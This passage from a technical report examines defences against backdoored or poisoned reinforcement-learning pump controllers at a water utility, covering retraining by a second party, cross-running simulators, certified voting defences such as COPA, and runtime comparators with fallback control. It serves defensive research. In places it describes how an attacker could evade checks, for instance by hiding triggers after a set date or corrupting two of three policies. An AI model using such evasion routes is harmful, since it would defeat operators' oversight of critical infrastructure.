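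The states for the comparison should come from the historian, both simulators and the vendor's training log. The log is especially useful against a tampered simulator, because any trigger the policy learned must have appeared in training. A reviewer would struggle to recognise the triggered states by eye, but a program could look for a large group of states in which the vendor's policy gives nearly the same commands regardless of tank levels and demand, while the commands from the second party's policies vary. Running two networks the size of the utility's on all 10 million logged states takes about five minutes at 10 billion operations a second.

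Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that find such correlations, and expect false alarms to be hard to avoid. This version is untested and would miss a trigger that the training library inserted after the log recorded the readings. The vendor could remove incriminating entries from the log, but a replay regenerates the log.

### Running each policy in the other's simulator

Comparing single actions can miss faults that build up over hours. For a closed-loop comparison, in which each action affects the next readings, each policy runs in both simulators, giving four results.

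Suppose somebody lowered pump 3's efficiency from 79% to 69% in the vendor's simulator, while pump 2 has an efficiency of 74% in both. The vendor's policy learns to prefer pump 2, and the second party's policy learns to prefer pump 3. To deliver 100 kWh of energy to the water, a pump uses 100 kWh divided by its efficiency:

| | Vendor's simulator | Second party's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's policy (pump 2) | 135.1 kWh | 135.1 kWh |
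| Second party's policy (pump 3) | 144.9 kWh | 126.6 kWh |

Each policy outperforms the other in its own simulator. An operator who tested the vendor's policy only in the vendor's simulator would think it the better of the two, although on the real pumps it would use 6.8% more electricity. The four results show that the simulators differ, but someone has to measure pump 3 to find out which one is right.

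Cross-running works well for finding false parameters and weak reward code. It is less likely to find a backdoor, because an untampered second simulator is unlikely to produce the trigger. Running the second party's policy in a tampered simulator is more promising. That policy never learned to respond to the trigger, so the simulator would keep overriding it with random actions and it would perform worse. A careful attacker could prevent this by having the simulator stop showing triggers after, say, ten million steps or a certain date.

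### How many states are enough

Suppose the two policies disagree dangerously in some region, and a randomly drawn state falls in that region with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss it is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. For 95% confidence of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The utility's simulator produces 500 states a second on one processor core.

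| Probability of the region | States needed | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1.7 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 69 days |

These times are optimistic, because successive states are only five minutes apart and resemble each other. If only one state per simulated day counts as an independent sample, the 1.7 hours become 20 days. Using more processor cores would shorten the time.

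By the same rule, if 3 million independent draws reveal no dangerous disagreement, the operator can be 95% confident that such states make up less than about one in a million of the states it sampled from. At the utility's 105,120 decisions a year, a one-in-a-million state would come up by chance about once in 9.5 years. That would be reassuring if the fault were accidental, but it offers little reassurance against an attacker who can produce the trigger on purpose.

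If the trigger never occurs among the states being sampled, *p* is zero and no sample is large enough. Rathbun and colleagues define the attack so that triggered states lie outside the task's normal states. The utility could draw sensor readings at random instead of using realistic ones. A trigger that requires five sensors to be in a particular tenth of their ranges has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and two networks can process the necessary 300,000 draws in about nine seconds. With ten sensors, it takes 30 billion draws, or about ten days, and with all 20 it is infeasible. Most random readings also describe impossible plant states, such as full flow with every pump off. Untampered policies have never trained on such states and will constantly disagree about them, which makes a real trigger hard to pick out.

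### Searching for the worst disagreement

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a guided search to find sequences of inputs that make a policy fail. It tries some inputs, simulates what follows and records how much reward the policy loses. It then divides its next tries between new random inputs and inputs close to the most damaging one so far. The search needs a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but not the policy's parameters or any clean training data.

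They compared the guided search with random search in 500 trials of up to 1,000 simulated episodes each. In a contest between simulated humanoid robots, the guided search found a working trigger in 99.7% of trials and random search in 3.0%. On a simulated wireless network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, the figures were 73.5% and 1.5%. The program reported no triggers in clean policies.

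Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers. The search also relies on inputs close to the trigger causing slightly worse behaviour, which guides it towards the trigger. If a trigger does nothing until every sensor matches, the search would be little better than random. An operator with two policies could search for the largest gap between their simulated outcomes instead of the largest loss of reward. This might help to separate a backdoor from a difficult situation, in which both policies would do badly, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

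Their experiments, like those of Rathbun and Gong and their colleagues, used robots, games and other simulated tasks, and Wheeler's used compilers. None of these four projects had a second party retrain an industrial controller, so they don't show how often the whole procedure would detect tampering at a plant. An operator could get a rough estimate by planting harmless backdoors in test policies and counting how many the second party finds.

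### Settling differences

For each serious disagreement, the operator runs both policies from the same state for a simulated day in both simulators. If both stay within the limits at similar cost, an engineer records the difference as harmless. If one does not, the operator needs to find the cause, and swapping inputs one at a time takes fairly little compute. The second party retrains with the vendor's pump curves and everything else unchanged, then with only the vendor's reward code swapped in, and so on. If its policy starts to avoid pump 3 only after the first swap, the pump curves are responsible. Four swaps at 5.6 hours each take about 22 hours on one core. Finally, the operator checks the suspect file against the plant, because retraining can identify the file responsible but not which party's version describes the pump correctly.

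Many of these differences will be innocent. The vendor may have read "minimum pressure" as an hourly average while the second party read it as a limit at every moment. In that case, the operator should correct the specification and have both parties retrain. Meanwhile, the fallback controller or an earlier approved policy should run the pumps. The rules should name the person who decides and set a deadline, or commercial pressure will tend to favour whichever policy is ready to install.

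### A dishonest or careless second party

A second party could save effort by asking the vendor for a copy of its policy, retraining it slightly and reporting close agreement. Exchanging digests first doesn't prevent this if the two cooperate. The operator can require a provenance record from the second party and replay its run too, which would expose a copied policy unless the copy was among the declared inputs. Carelessness is probably more common than collusion, and the planted backdoor is a good test for carelessness.

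A second party could also plant its own backdoor. If the operator installs the vendor's policy and uses the second party's only for comparison, that backdoor never controls the pumps, although it may cause false alarms. Wheeler makes the same argument about his second compiler, that an attacker has to subvert two separate products in compatible ways. If the operator installs the second party's policy instead, it can use the vendor's policy as the check.

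### Vendor secrecy

Vendors concerned about trade secrets need to share less for retraining than for a replay, because the second party works from the operator's specification and doesn't need the vendor's simulator or reward code. For the comparison, the vendor can supply its policy as a sealed program that accepts readings and returns commands, which is all that Chen and colleagues' search requires. Cross-running does need the vendor's simulator, but a compiled copy on the operator's isolated machine is enough. Someone with unlimited access to the sealed policy could train an imitation from its outputs, so the operator should run the queries itself and give the second party only the results of the comparison.

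If a vendor refuses even this, a body that both sides trust could do the retraining. Wheeler proposes such organisations for compilers. They would examine proprietary source code in private and publish only the digests of the programs that passed. An equivalent body for control policies could keep its own simulators and report its findings to the operator without passing on the vendor's files.

The utility also has to give the second party sensitive pump data, network layouts and historian exports, which would help someone planning an attack on the water supply. It can replace place names with codes and leave out readings that the task doesn't need, but a usable simulator still reveals a lot about the network. A small utility may reasonably prefer to have its own engineers retrain the policy, even though they are less independent than an outside company.

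## Dividing the training data among several policies to limit poisoning

A plant usually has only one historian, so a second party that retrains the policy will usually train on the same records, and retraining will reveal little about whether they were altered. For a policy that learns directly from logged data, the operator can limit the damage by dividing the log into groups. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory (a recorded run of sensor readings, commands and rewards) to exactly one group. The operator trains one policy on each group, and the policies vote on every command. Someone who adds three false trajectories can then corrupt at most three votes.

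The method comes from image classification. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *COPA* and worked out how much tampering a vote among the policies can withstand.

### From the vote margin to a guarantee

The rule that assigns trajectories to groups must depend only on each trajectory's contents. Wu and colleagues computed a number from those contents, such as the sum of all the pixel values in a recorded game, divided it by the number of groups, and used the remainder as the group number. Assigning trajectories to groups in rotation would not work, because one false trajectory inserted at the start would shift all the later ones into different groups and change every policy. Training must also be repeatable, or a policy's vote could change even when its data had not.

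Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 to start a pump. Adding or deleting a trajectory changes one group, and the guarantee assumes the worst, that the policy trained on that group now votes however the attacker likes. Each change therefore moves at most one vote from one side to the other. After *K* changes, the count is at worst 35 − *K* to 15 + *K*. "Start" still wins after nine changes, by 26 to 24. After ten, the vote is tied at 25 each, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the vote tolerates

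*K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋*

changes, where *n₁* is the number of votes for the winner, *n₂* is the number for the runner-up, *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the rule may put the new version in a different group. Ten changes therefore cover only five replaced trajectories. With 50 groups, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes, however long the log is.

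The operator doesn't need to know that the log is clean. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that this kind of guarantee also holds when the training data has already been tampered with. If the utility's log produces a vote of 35 to 15 and tampering involved nine or fewer changes, the untampered log would have led to the same decision to start the pump, though that decision could still be wrong.

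### COPA's voting rules and results

Wu and colleagues propose three ways of counting votes. The simplest uses only the votes on the current state. Another adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent states, which helps when the best action rarely changes. The last chooses the number of recent states at every step to get the largest average margin.

In one example, six policies split three to three on the current state, so a single change could alter the decision. Over the last seven states, they voted 36 to 6. A corrupted policy can switch at most seven votes, which would reduce the margin of 30 by 14, so the decision survives two corrupted policies. With the adjustable window, the decision survives only one, because an attacker can also influence which window the rule chooses.

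COPA also gives a lower limit on total reward. For a given number of changes to the training data, it works out which actions an attacker could force in each state, follows every possible path, and reports the lowest total. The number of paths grows so fast that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in one game and 75 in another. The search also assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, so it can't be used for a water network with unpredictable demand. For a plant, only the guarantee on single actions is therefore of much use.

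They tested COPA on two Atari games and a driving simulator. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road, and in Breakout, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. These are the results for the simplest voting rule and one learning algorithm, DQN:

| Environment | Reward, one policy trained on all the data | Reward, 30 groups | Changes tolerated, 30 groups | Reward, 50 groups | Changes tolerated, 50 groups |
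|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.90 | 9.9 | 10.95 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 58.65 | 1.1 | 60.25 | 2.1 |
| Highway (driving) | 28.90 | 28.07 | 4.4 | 29.05 | 7.2 |

The number of changes tolerated is an average over all the decisions in a run. It is high in Freeway because moving forward is nearly always right and the policies agree. In Breakout, the right move changes constantly and the policies often disagree, so two changes are enough to use up the average margin. Reward in Breakout also seems to drop a lot, but the single policy's scores varied so widely (a standard deviation of 117) that the size of the drop is uncertain.

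Counting votes over several states can make a policy perform much worse. In Highway, a four-state window reduced the reward with 50 groups from 29.05 to 13.43 because the car changed its actions too rarely for the traffic. At the utility, the same window would include votes up to 15 minutes old, so the policy would probably respond too slowly to a burst main.

### Adding noise instead of dividing the log

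*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence of each trajectory without separating the data into groups. At each training step, the method caps how far any one trajectory can move the policy's parameters, then adds random noise to the update. This technique, called differential privacy, was originally developed to protect personal data. Liu, Cullen and colleagues train 50 policies this way, each with different noise.

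The resulting guarantee is about probabilities. If *J* is the expected total reward after training on the clean log, then the expected reward after training on the poisoned log is at least

*e^(−ε) (J − bδ)*

where *b* is the largest possible reward, and *ε* and *δ* limit how much the altered trajectories can shift the probability of any result. More altered trajectories raise *ε*, and more noise lowers it. With *ε* = 0.5 and a negligible *δ*, the policy would keep at least 61% of its expected reward. Unlike COPA's limit on reward, this one allows for random events and covers the policy's average performance, not just one particular run.

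The method's guarantee on total reward applies to continuous actions, but its guarantee on single actions requires a short list of possible actions, as COPA's does. Liu and colleagues tested continuous actions on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. At the middle noise setting, the average reward fell from 96.5 to 87.0 before any poisoning. The guaranteed minimum was 48.8 with 10% of the 2,000 trajectories poisoned and 23.2 with 20% poisoned. Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. When Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the rewards in 10% of the trajectories, the average reward was still 68.5.

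A guarantee of 56% of normal performance is too weak for a plant. It would not rule out sabotage that wastes 3% of the electricity, and a policy that performs well on average can still leave customers without pressure for one night.

Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway their noise method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages appear to come from logs of very different sizes. Theirs is 70 of 976 trajectories, while COPA's is about 10 of 121,892, so the improvement is closer to sevenfold than nine-hundredfold. They also ran COPA on their own log with 50 groups. Its single actions tolerated 10.1 changes on average, against 58.7 for the noise method at about the same reward. In Breakout, the gap was much smaller, at 6.6 for COPA and 7.6 for the noise method.

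An attacker who knew the noise in advance could tailor poisoned data to it. The operator should therefore pick the random seeds only after freezing the historian export, which is also the order replay requires.

### Voting on pump speeds

Pump speeds are continuous, so 50 policies may propose 50 different speeds and no speed will have a majority. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, solve this for models that predict a number by taking the median of an odd number of models. If *m* of *T* models give a value at or below some limit, the median stays at or below it after up to

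*R = m − (T + 1)/2*

changes. Suppose the utility trains 51 policies and wants a pump to run at 60% to 80% of full speed. If 45 policies propose 80% or less, the upper limit tolerates 45 − 26 = 19 changes. If 48 propose 60% or more, the lower limit tolerates 22. The guarantee for the whole range is the smaller number, 19.

In tests on prediction tasks, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half the predictions even if 1% of the training data was corrupted. They did not test control, where each command affects the next reading. Their guarantee would still hold for any one set of readings, but it would not limit the effect of many small errors in a row.

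Taking the median separately for each pump causes another problem. Suppose 17 of the 51 policies run only pump 1, 17 run only pump 2 and 17 run only pump 3. For each pump, 34 policies output a speed of zero, so all three medians are zero and no water flows, even though every policy would have run one pump. The utility can avoid this by having the policies output a single number, such as the total flow into a tank, and letting a conventional controller choose the pumps.

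### Dividing a plant's log

COPA's logs contained more than 100,000 separate trajectories. The utility has one continuous record, and cutting a year of it into days gives only 365. With 50 groups, each policy would learn from about a week of operation. If a main burst three times that year, at most three groups would contain a burst, and the policies trained without one, at least 47 of them, would outvote the rest. If days are assigned to groups at random, an event has to occur about 35 times for half the groups to be expected to contain it.

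Tampering with a plant also tends to affect consecutive days. Someone who biases a pressure sensor for three weeks alters 21 days of data, which a rule that assigns each day separately could spread over 21 groups. A vote of 35 to 15 tolerates at most ten corrupted groups.

Wang and Feizi group data by time instead. They train one model on each month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. The guarantee then depends on how long the tampering lasted, not on how many records it changed. They tested this by having the models sort news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the result was guaranteed against tampering that lasted as long as six to nine months, with little loss of accuracy. Monthly groups would suit a water utility badly, though, because a policy trained only on January's data would have no examples of summer demand.

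A compromise is to assign the weeks in rotation to 13 groups. The first group gets weeks 1, 14, 27 and 40, the second gets weeks 2, 15, 28 and 41, and so on, so that every group has a week from each season. Three weeks of tampering can touch at most four calendar weeks, and so four groups. If 11 of the 13 policies propose a flow within the limit, the median tolerates 11 − 7 = 4 corrupted groups, which is just enough. Because weeks are assigned by date, an altered reading stays in its original group and affects only one policy's vote instead of two.

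This arrangement is only a suggestion and has not been tested on plant data. It also depends on the timestamps being trustworthy. Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker cannot set them directly, but a historian's administrator may be able to.

### Choosing the number of groups

More groups tolerate more tampering but leave each policy with less data. The operator can start from the tampering it wants to withstand:

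1. Convert the longest tampering to be tolerated into a number of corrupted groups, *K*. With weekly blocks, three weeks becomes four groups.
2. Estimate how many untampered policies, *d*, will propose something beyond the limit anyway. A trial set of policies gives a first figure, which should come from difficult situations such as a burst main or a failed pump, because policies disagree most there.
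3. Train *T* = 2(*K* + *d*) + 1 policies. With *K* = 4 and *d* = 2, that is 13.
4. Before training them all, train one policy on a single group's data and test it. If it performs too badly, wait for more data or accept a smaller *K*. With three years of records, each of the 13 groups has 12 weeks.
5. After training, calculate the number of tolerated changes for every decision in the acceptance tests, and report how many fall short of *K*. An average can hide a weak guarantee at the moments that matter.

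How much performance drops depends on how much data each group keeps. With 50 groups and more than 2,400 trajectories in each, COPA's Freeway reward was 9% lower than a single policy's. Liu and colleagues used smaller logs, with about 20 trajectories per group in Freeway and 73 in Breakout. COPA's reward on these logs was 18% lower in Freeway and 15% lower in Breakout than that of their own method with the noise turned off. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but the utility's 28-day groups look more like those in the smaller logs, so the utility should prepare for a noticeable loss.

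### Tampering that reaches every group

COPA's guarantee is expressed as a number of altered trajectories, and it does not cover a poisoned simulator that all the policies share. If the policies train in that simulator, or learn from trajectories it produced, they can all acquire the same backdoor and vote the same way when it is triggered. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on the guarantee when an attacker can change many trajectories or modify the training algorithm.

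Altered data can also span more groups than a vote can tolerate. Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the records in their experiments on logged data. A tenth of the utility's year is about 37 days, and an attacker could pick each day from a different group. That would affect 37 of the 50 groups, but a vote among 50 policies can tolerate changes to at most 25. An export script that shifts one sensor's timestamps throughout the year corrupts every group, and so does a sensor that has given false readings since installation.

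To protect against corrupted sensors, the operator could divide the sensors, rather than the training records, among the policies. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes this method, called feature partition aggregation. It guarantees that the output will hold up to a certain number of altered inputs, and it can use a median for continuous outputs. If the utility gave each of five policies four of its 20 sensors and all five agreed, corrupting two sensors would not change the median. But a policy with data from only four sensors may be unable to run the network safely.

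Dividing the log can still help a little when policies train in a simulator. The guarantee allows any repeatable procedure that turns one group's data into one policy, so the utility could calibrate a separate copy of the simulator on each group and train a policy in each copy. False readings from a few weeks would distort only a few copies. But all 13 copies would run the same hydraulic solver, so a backdoor in the solver would reach every policy.

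## Comparing separately trained policies while the plant runs

An operator with two or three separately trained policies can run them all on the live plant, with each reading the same sensors. A comparator (a small program or device) checks their commands against each other before any command reaches a pump, and the fallback controller takes over if they disagree. This can catch a backdoor that every earlier test missed, because the comparison is still running when the trigger appears.

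Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a similar design in the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 airliner. Two different programs run on separate microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay, and the crew can still fly and land safely. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red to stop the trains. A water utility can't stop pumping for long, so its fallback has to be a working controller.

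### Two policies, three policies, or one policy with a checker

With two policies, the comparator can send the pumps the average of the two commands while the commands are close. When the commands disagree, they don't show which policy is at fault, so the comparator raises an alarm and hands control to the fallback controller.

With three policies, the comparator can send the median. Suppose two honest policies set a pump to 62% and 68% of full speed, and a corrupted one sets it to 0%. The median is 62%, whereas the average would be 43%. If the corrupted policy commands 100%, the median is 68%. In general, if the honest commands are *a* ≤ *b* and the corrupted one is *c*, then

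*median = min(max(a, c), b)*

which is never below *a* or above *b*. The corrupted policy can still choose any value in between, so it has more influence when the honest policies are further apart.

The median of three commands can hide a serious disagreement, because it exists even when all three are far apart. A majority vote makes the disagreement visible. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes a system in which a majority vote gives no output if all three classifiers choose different signs. A comparator that uses the median should therefore also check how far apart the commands are.

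The operator can also let one policy run the pumps while another only checks it. The pumps then follow one consistent strategy, and a corrupted checker can cause false alarms but can't move a pump.

| Arrangement | What one corrupted policy can do | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies, averaged, with an alarm | Shift the command by up to half the threshold | The fallback controller takes over |
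| Three policies, median | Choose any value between the two honest commands | The policies stay in control while two agree, otherwise the fallback takes over |
| One active policy, one silent checker | Shift the command by up to the threshold if it is active, or cause false alarms if it is the checker | The fallback controller takes over |

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, a proposal without experiments, call for four modules to tolerate one faulty one. Their rule comes from distributed computing, where modules reach agreement by exchanging messages and a faulty one can tell different things to different peers. A comparator that receives a single command from each policy needs only three, but the operator then has to trust the comparator.

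### Sound strategies with an unsound average

Suppose a pump at full speed can lift water 60 metres, and the tank is 40 metres up. The height a pump can lift water is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. One policy runs pump 1 at 90% and leaves pump 2 off, and another does the reverse. Either policy works, because a pump at 90% can lift water about 49 metres. Averaging the two policies' outputs runs both pumps at 45%, which lifts water only about 12 metres, so none reaches the tank.

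Taking the median separately for each pump can fail in the same way, as it did with the 51 policies. If a corrupted third policy commands 45% for both pumps, both medians are 45%, and the tank still gets no water.

The comparator can avoid the problem by never mixing commands. It looks for two policies whose speeds are within the threshold of each other on every pump, and sends the whole command from one of them. If only one policy is corrupted, at least one of any such pair is uncorrupted, so the command sent is always within the threshold of an uncorrupted policy's command. In the example, no pair is close enough, so the fallback takes over. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes how NASA's AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter with three flight control computers, also sent its actuators one computer's command instead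 of an average.

The comparator should also keep using the same policy as long as another policy agrees with it. If it alternated between a policy that fills the tank before midnight and one that fills it before dawn, the tank might still be half empty after dawn.

### Setting the threshold and the delay

A difference that lasts for one decision may be harmless, so the comparator needs both a threshold and a persistence time, which is how long the difference must last before the comparator acts. The utility can set them as follows:

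1. **Measure normal disagreement.** Run the policies side by side for several months with their outputs disconnected, while the existing controller runs the pumps. Add simulated upsets such as a burst main. At every decision, record the largest difference in speed on any pump.
2. **Find the largest harmless difference.** In a simulator, shift the commands by a constant amount in the worst direction for a week, and increase the amount until pressure, tank level or electricity use leaves its limits. The threshold has to be lower than this, because a corrupted policy can stay just below it indefinitely.
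3. **Set the persistence time.** Work out how long the plant can withstand the worst possible command, then subtract the time the fallback controller needs to recover.
4. **Count the false alarms** that these settings would have caused in the first step. If there are too many, the policies are too different to compare, and the operator should tighten the task specification or compare a single quantity such as total flow.
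5. **Write down the rule for returning** from fallback.
6. **Test the settings** with false commands and with a policy that contains a harmless planted backdoor.
7. **Review and sign the settings** like any other file that affects the pumps.

Suppose the comparator acts on the third disagreement in a row. A corrupted policy that stops every pump can then run for ten minutes before the fallback takes over. If customers draw 100 litres a second from a tank with 500 cubic metres to spare, the tank loses 60 cubic metres in that time, which is tolerable. But stopping a pump suddenly can cause a damaging pressure surge within seconds. The comparator would act too late to prevent that, so each pump's own drive should limit how fast the pump changes speed.

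A fixed threshold can be too strict during rapid changes. On the AFTI/F-16, fast manoeuvres made working computers disagree, and the engineers widened the tolerance according to how quickly the signals were changing. A utility could do the same, but an attacker who knew the rule could open a few hydrants to widen the tolerance and then exploit it.

### False alarms

If untampered policies exceed the threshold in 0.1% of decisions, the utility's 105,120 decisions a year produce about 105 false alarms, or two a week. If a real attack came once in ten years, staff would see about 1,050 false alarms for each true one and would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

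Requiring several disagreements in a row before raising an alarm prevents fewer alarms than it would if disagreements were independent, because a storm or a failed pump can make policies disagree for an hour. If they were independent, two in a row would happen about once in ten years. Suppose instead that after one disagreement there is an 80% chance of another at the next decision. The 105 disagreements a year then form about 21 episodes, averaging five decisions each. About 13 of those episodes last at least three decisions, so requiring three disagreements in a row leaves about 13 alarms a year.

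The remaining alarms tend to come in unusual conditions, because that is when untampered policies differ most. In a ground test of the AFTI/F-16, vibration from firing the gun made the system declare working computers failed. At the utility, a burst main might switch the pumps to the fallback controller just when they most need good control. The operator should therefore test the fallback on the same upsets as the policies. Using three policies reduces the number of transfers to the fallback, because control can continue while any two agree.

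### Timing, rounding and memory

Even identical controllers can disagree if they read their sensors at different moments. The AFTI/F-16 had three identical computers that did not share a timing signal. In 177.2 flight hours, its flight control system had nine failures, seven of them because small timing differences made the computers switch modes at different moments. NASA's F-8 research aircraft, whose computers did share a timing signal, had no software problems in flight. Regenie and colleagues caution that the AFTI/F-16 was also much more complex, and that synchronisation alone does not determine reliability.

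A plant can avoid most timing errors by taking one numbered snapshot of all 20 sensors and giving every policy that snapshot. The comparator checks commands against each other only if they have the same number. It also needs a deadline, perhaps ten seconds, after which it counts a missing command as a disagreement. Waiting for the slowest policy adds a delay, which deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge as a drawback of keeping modules synchronized. A ten-second delay hardly matters when the pumps change speed every five minutes, but it would rule out the method for a loop that acts every second.

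Rounding can make two sound policies disagree, just as it can make two training runs diverge. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that programs that compare the results of limited-precision calculations can't be guaranteed to reach the same decision. If a tiny difference leads one policy to start a pump and the other to leave it off, the comparator detects a large disagreement even though neither policy has failed.

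Some policies keep an internal memory of past readings. A checker with memory can drift away from the active policy if it assumes the pumps followed its own commands, so the operator should design it to receive the commands the pumps actually got. After a restart, a policy has to rebuild its memory. deVadoss and Artzt suggest copying the state from the other modules, but separately trained networks store information differently, so one can't use another's memory. Feeding the restarted policy the 288 sets of readings from the last day would be more practical.

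Memory also makes a disagreement between policies harder to investigate. A backdoored policy could respond on Wednesday to a trigger it received on Monday, so the log needs to go back well before the disagreement.

### Moving to the fallback controller and back

Switching controllers can upset the process even if both work well. A PID controller's integral term can grow large while another controller runs the pumps. Suppose a pump is running at 70%, the PID's proportional term is 10%, and its integral term has grown to 95%. When the PID takes over, its first command is 105% and the pump jumps to full speed. To prevent this, engineers set the integral term at the moment of transfer, in this case to 60%, so that the PID's first command equals the pump's current speed.

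When NASA's experimental backup system on the F-8 aircraft took over, it started from the current sensor readings and the existing commands to the control surfaces. In tests, the switch caused no severe disturbance. But tampering complicates this method, because the current command may be harmful. If a corrupted policy has stopped the pumps, the fallback should instead use the last command on which the policies agreed and move the pumps towards it at a safe rate.

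The fallback also needs to be independent of what it replaces. In *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, Mackall (1988) reports that the AFTI/F-16 specification required an analogue backup that did not depend on the digital system's software. The specification also covered the disturbances that switching causes. At a plant, a PID controller that runs on the same device as the policies would fail or be compromised along with them.

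Returning control to the policies too readily can cause repeated switching. Suppose the policies disagree when the tank is below 40% full. The fallback controller refills it to 60%, the policies agree again and resume control, and the level falls below 40% again. This cycle could repeat several times a day. The utility might allow a return only after the difference between the policies has stayed below a stricter threshold for an hour. After a second transfer to fallback in the same day, it might keep the pumps on fallback until an engineer has found the cause.

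When the policies agree again after a disagreement, one of them may still have a backdoor whose trigger has gone. Returning to normal operation automatically could let that backdoor act again. It is safer for a person to replay the logged readings through each policy first and see which one changed its behaviour.

Even the counter that measures persistence needs testing. On HiMAT, a remotely piloted NASA aircraft, the counter kept counting past its maximum, wrapped around and cleared the fault, so a permanent failure looked intermittent. Engineers found the error in ground tests. In flight, brief failures cleared before the monitoring engineer could see them, so the team added a latch to keep them on the display. The utility's alarms should also stay on until somebody acknowledges them.

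### Knight and Leveson's experiment

All of these arrangements fail if the policies go wrong together. A common-mode failure is a fault that supposedly separate policies share because it comes from a common source. Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a vote among their outputs determines the result.

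In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether such programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

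Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and a preliminary analysis found that all the shared faults involved both universities. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one point between the other two is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One of their programs failed 231 tests because of this, including all 37 that another failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

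Knight and Leveson also point out the limits of their result. It concerned one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. It means only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, their response to supporters of the method, describes the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are independent.

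### Recent evidence on shared errors

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, including programs written in different languages by different agents.

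Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the 5,452 that did averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting seems to have removed most of the faults peculiar to one program but had almost no effect on the shared one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%.

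Neural networks also share errors. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two networks of similar design were wrong on 1.60% and 1.51% of images, and both gave the same wrong digit on 1.12%, so comparing their answers would not detect those errors. Independent errors would have coincided on at most 0.02%. Pairing the first network with one of a different design reduced undetected errors to 0.19%, partly because the new network was more accurate by itself. Disagreements rose from 0.73% to 1.58%, so a more varied pair might also cause more false alarms at a plant.

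These experiments concern accidental errors in programs and image classifiers, and none involved tampering or a control policy. They are a good reason to expect untampered policies to make the same mistakes in difficult situations, and a comparator would miss those shared mistakes. They are less informative about backdoors, which two policies are unlikely to share unless they have a common source.

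### How much a shared source matters

Suppose each of three policies has a 1% chance of being corrupted. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least two are corrupted is

*3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.*

If the whole risk comes from a simulator that all three share, they are either all clean or all corrupted, and the probability returns to 1%. The three policies then agree on the harmful command, so the comparator stays silent. Most real cases lie in between:

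| Part of each policy's 1% risk that comes from a shared source | Chance that at least two are corrupted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance is four times as high as with full independence. A deliberate attacker raises it further, because random faults affect policies separately, while someone who wants to get past the comparator will try to corrupt two of them.

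### What must differ

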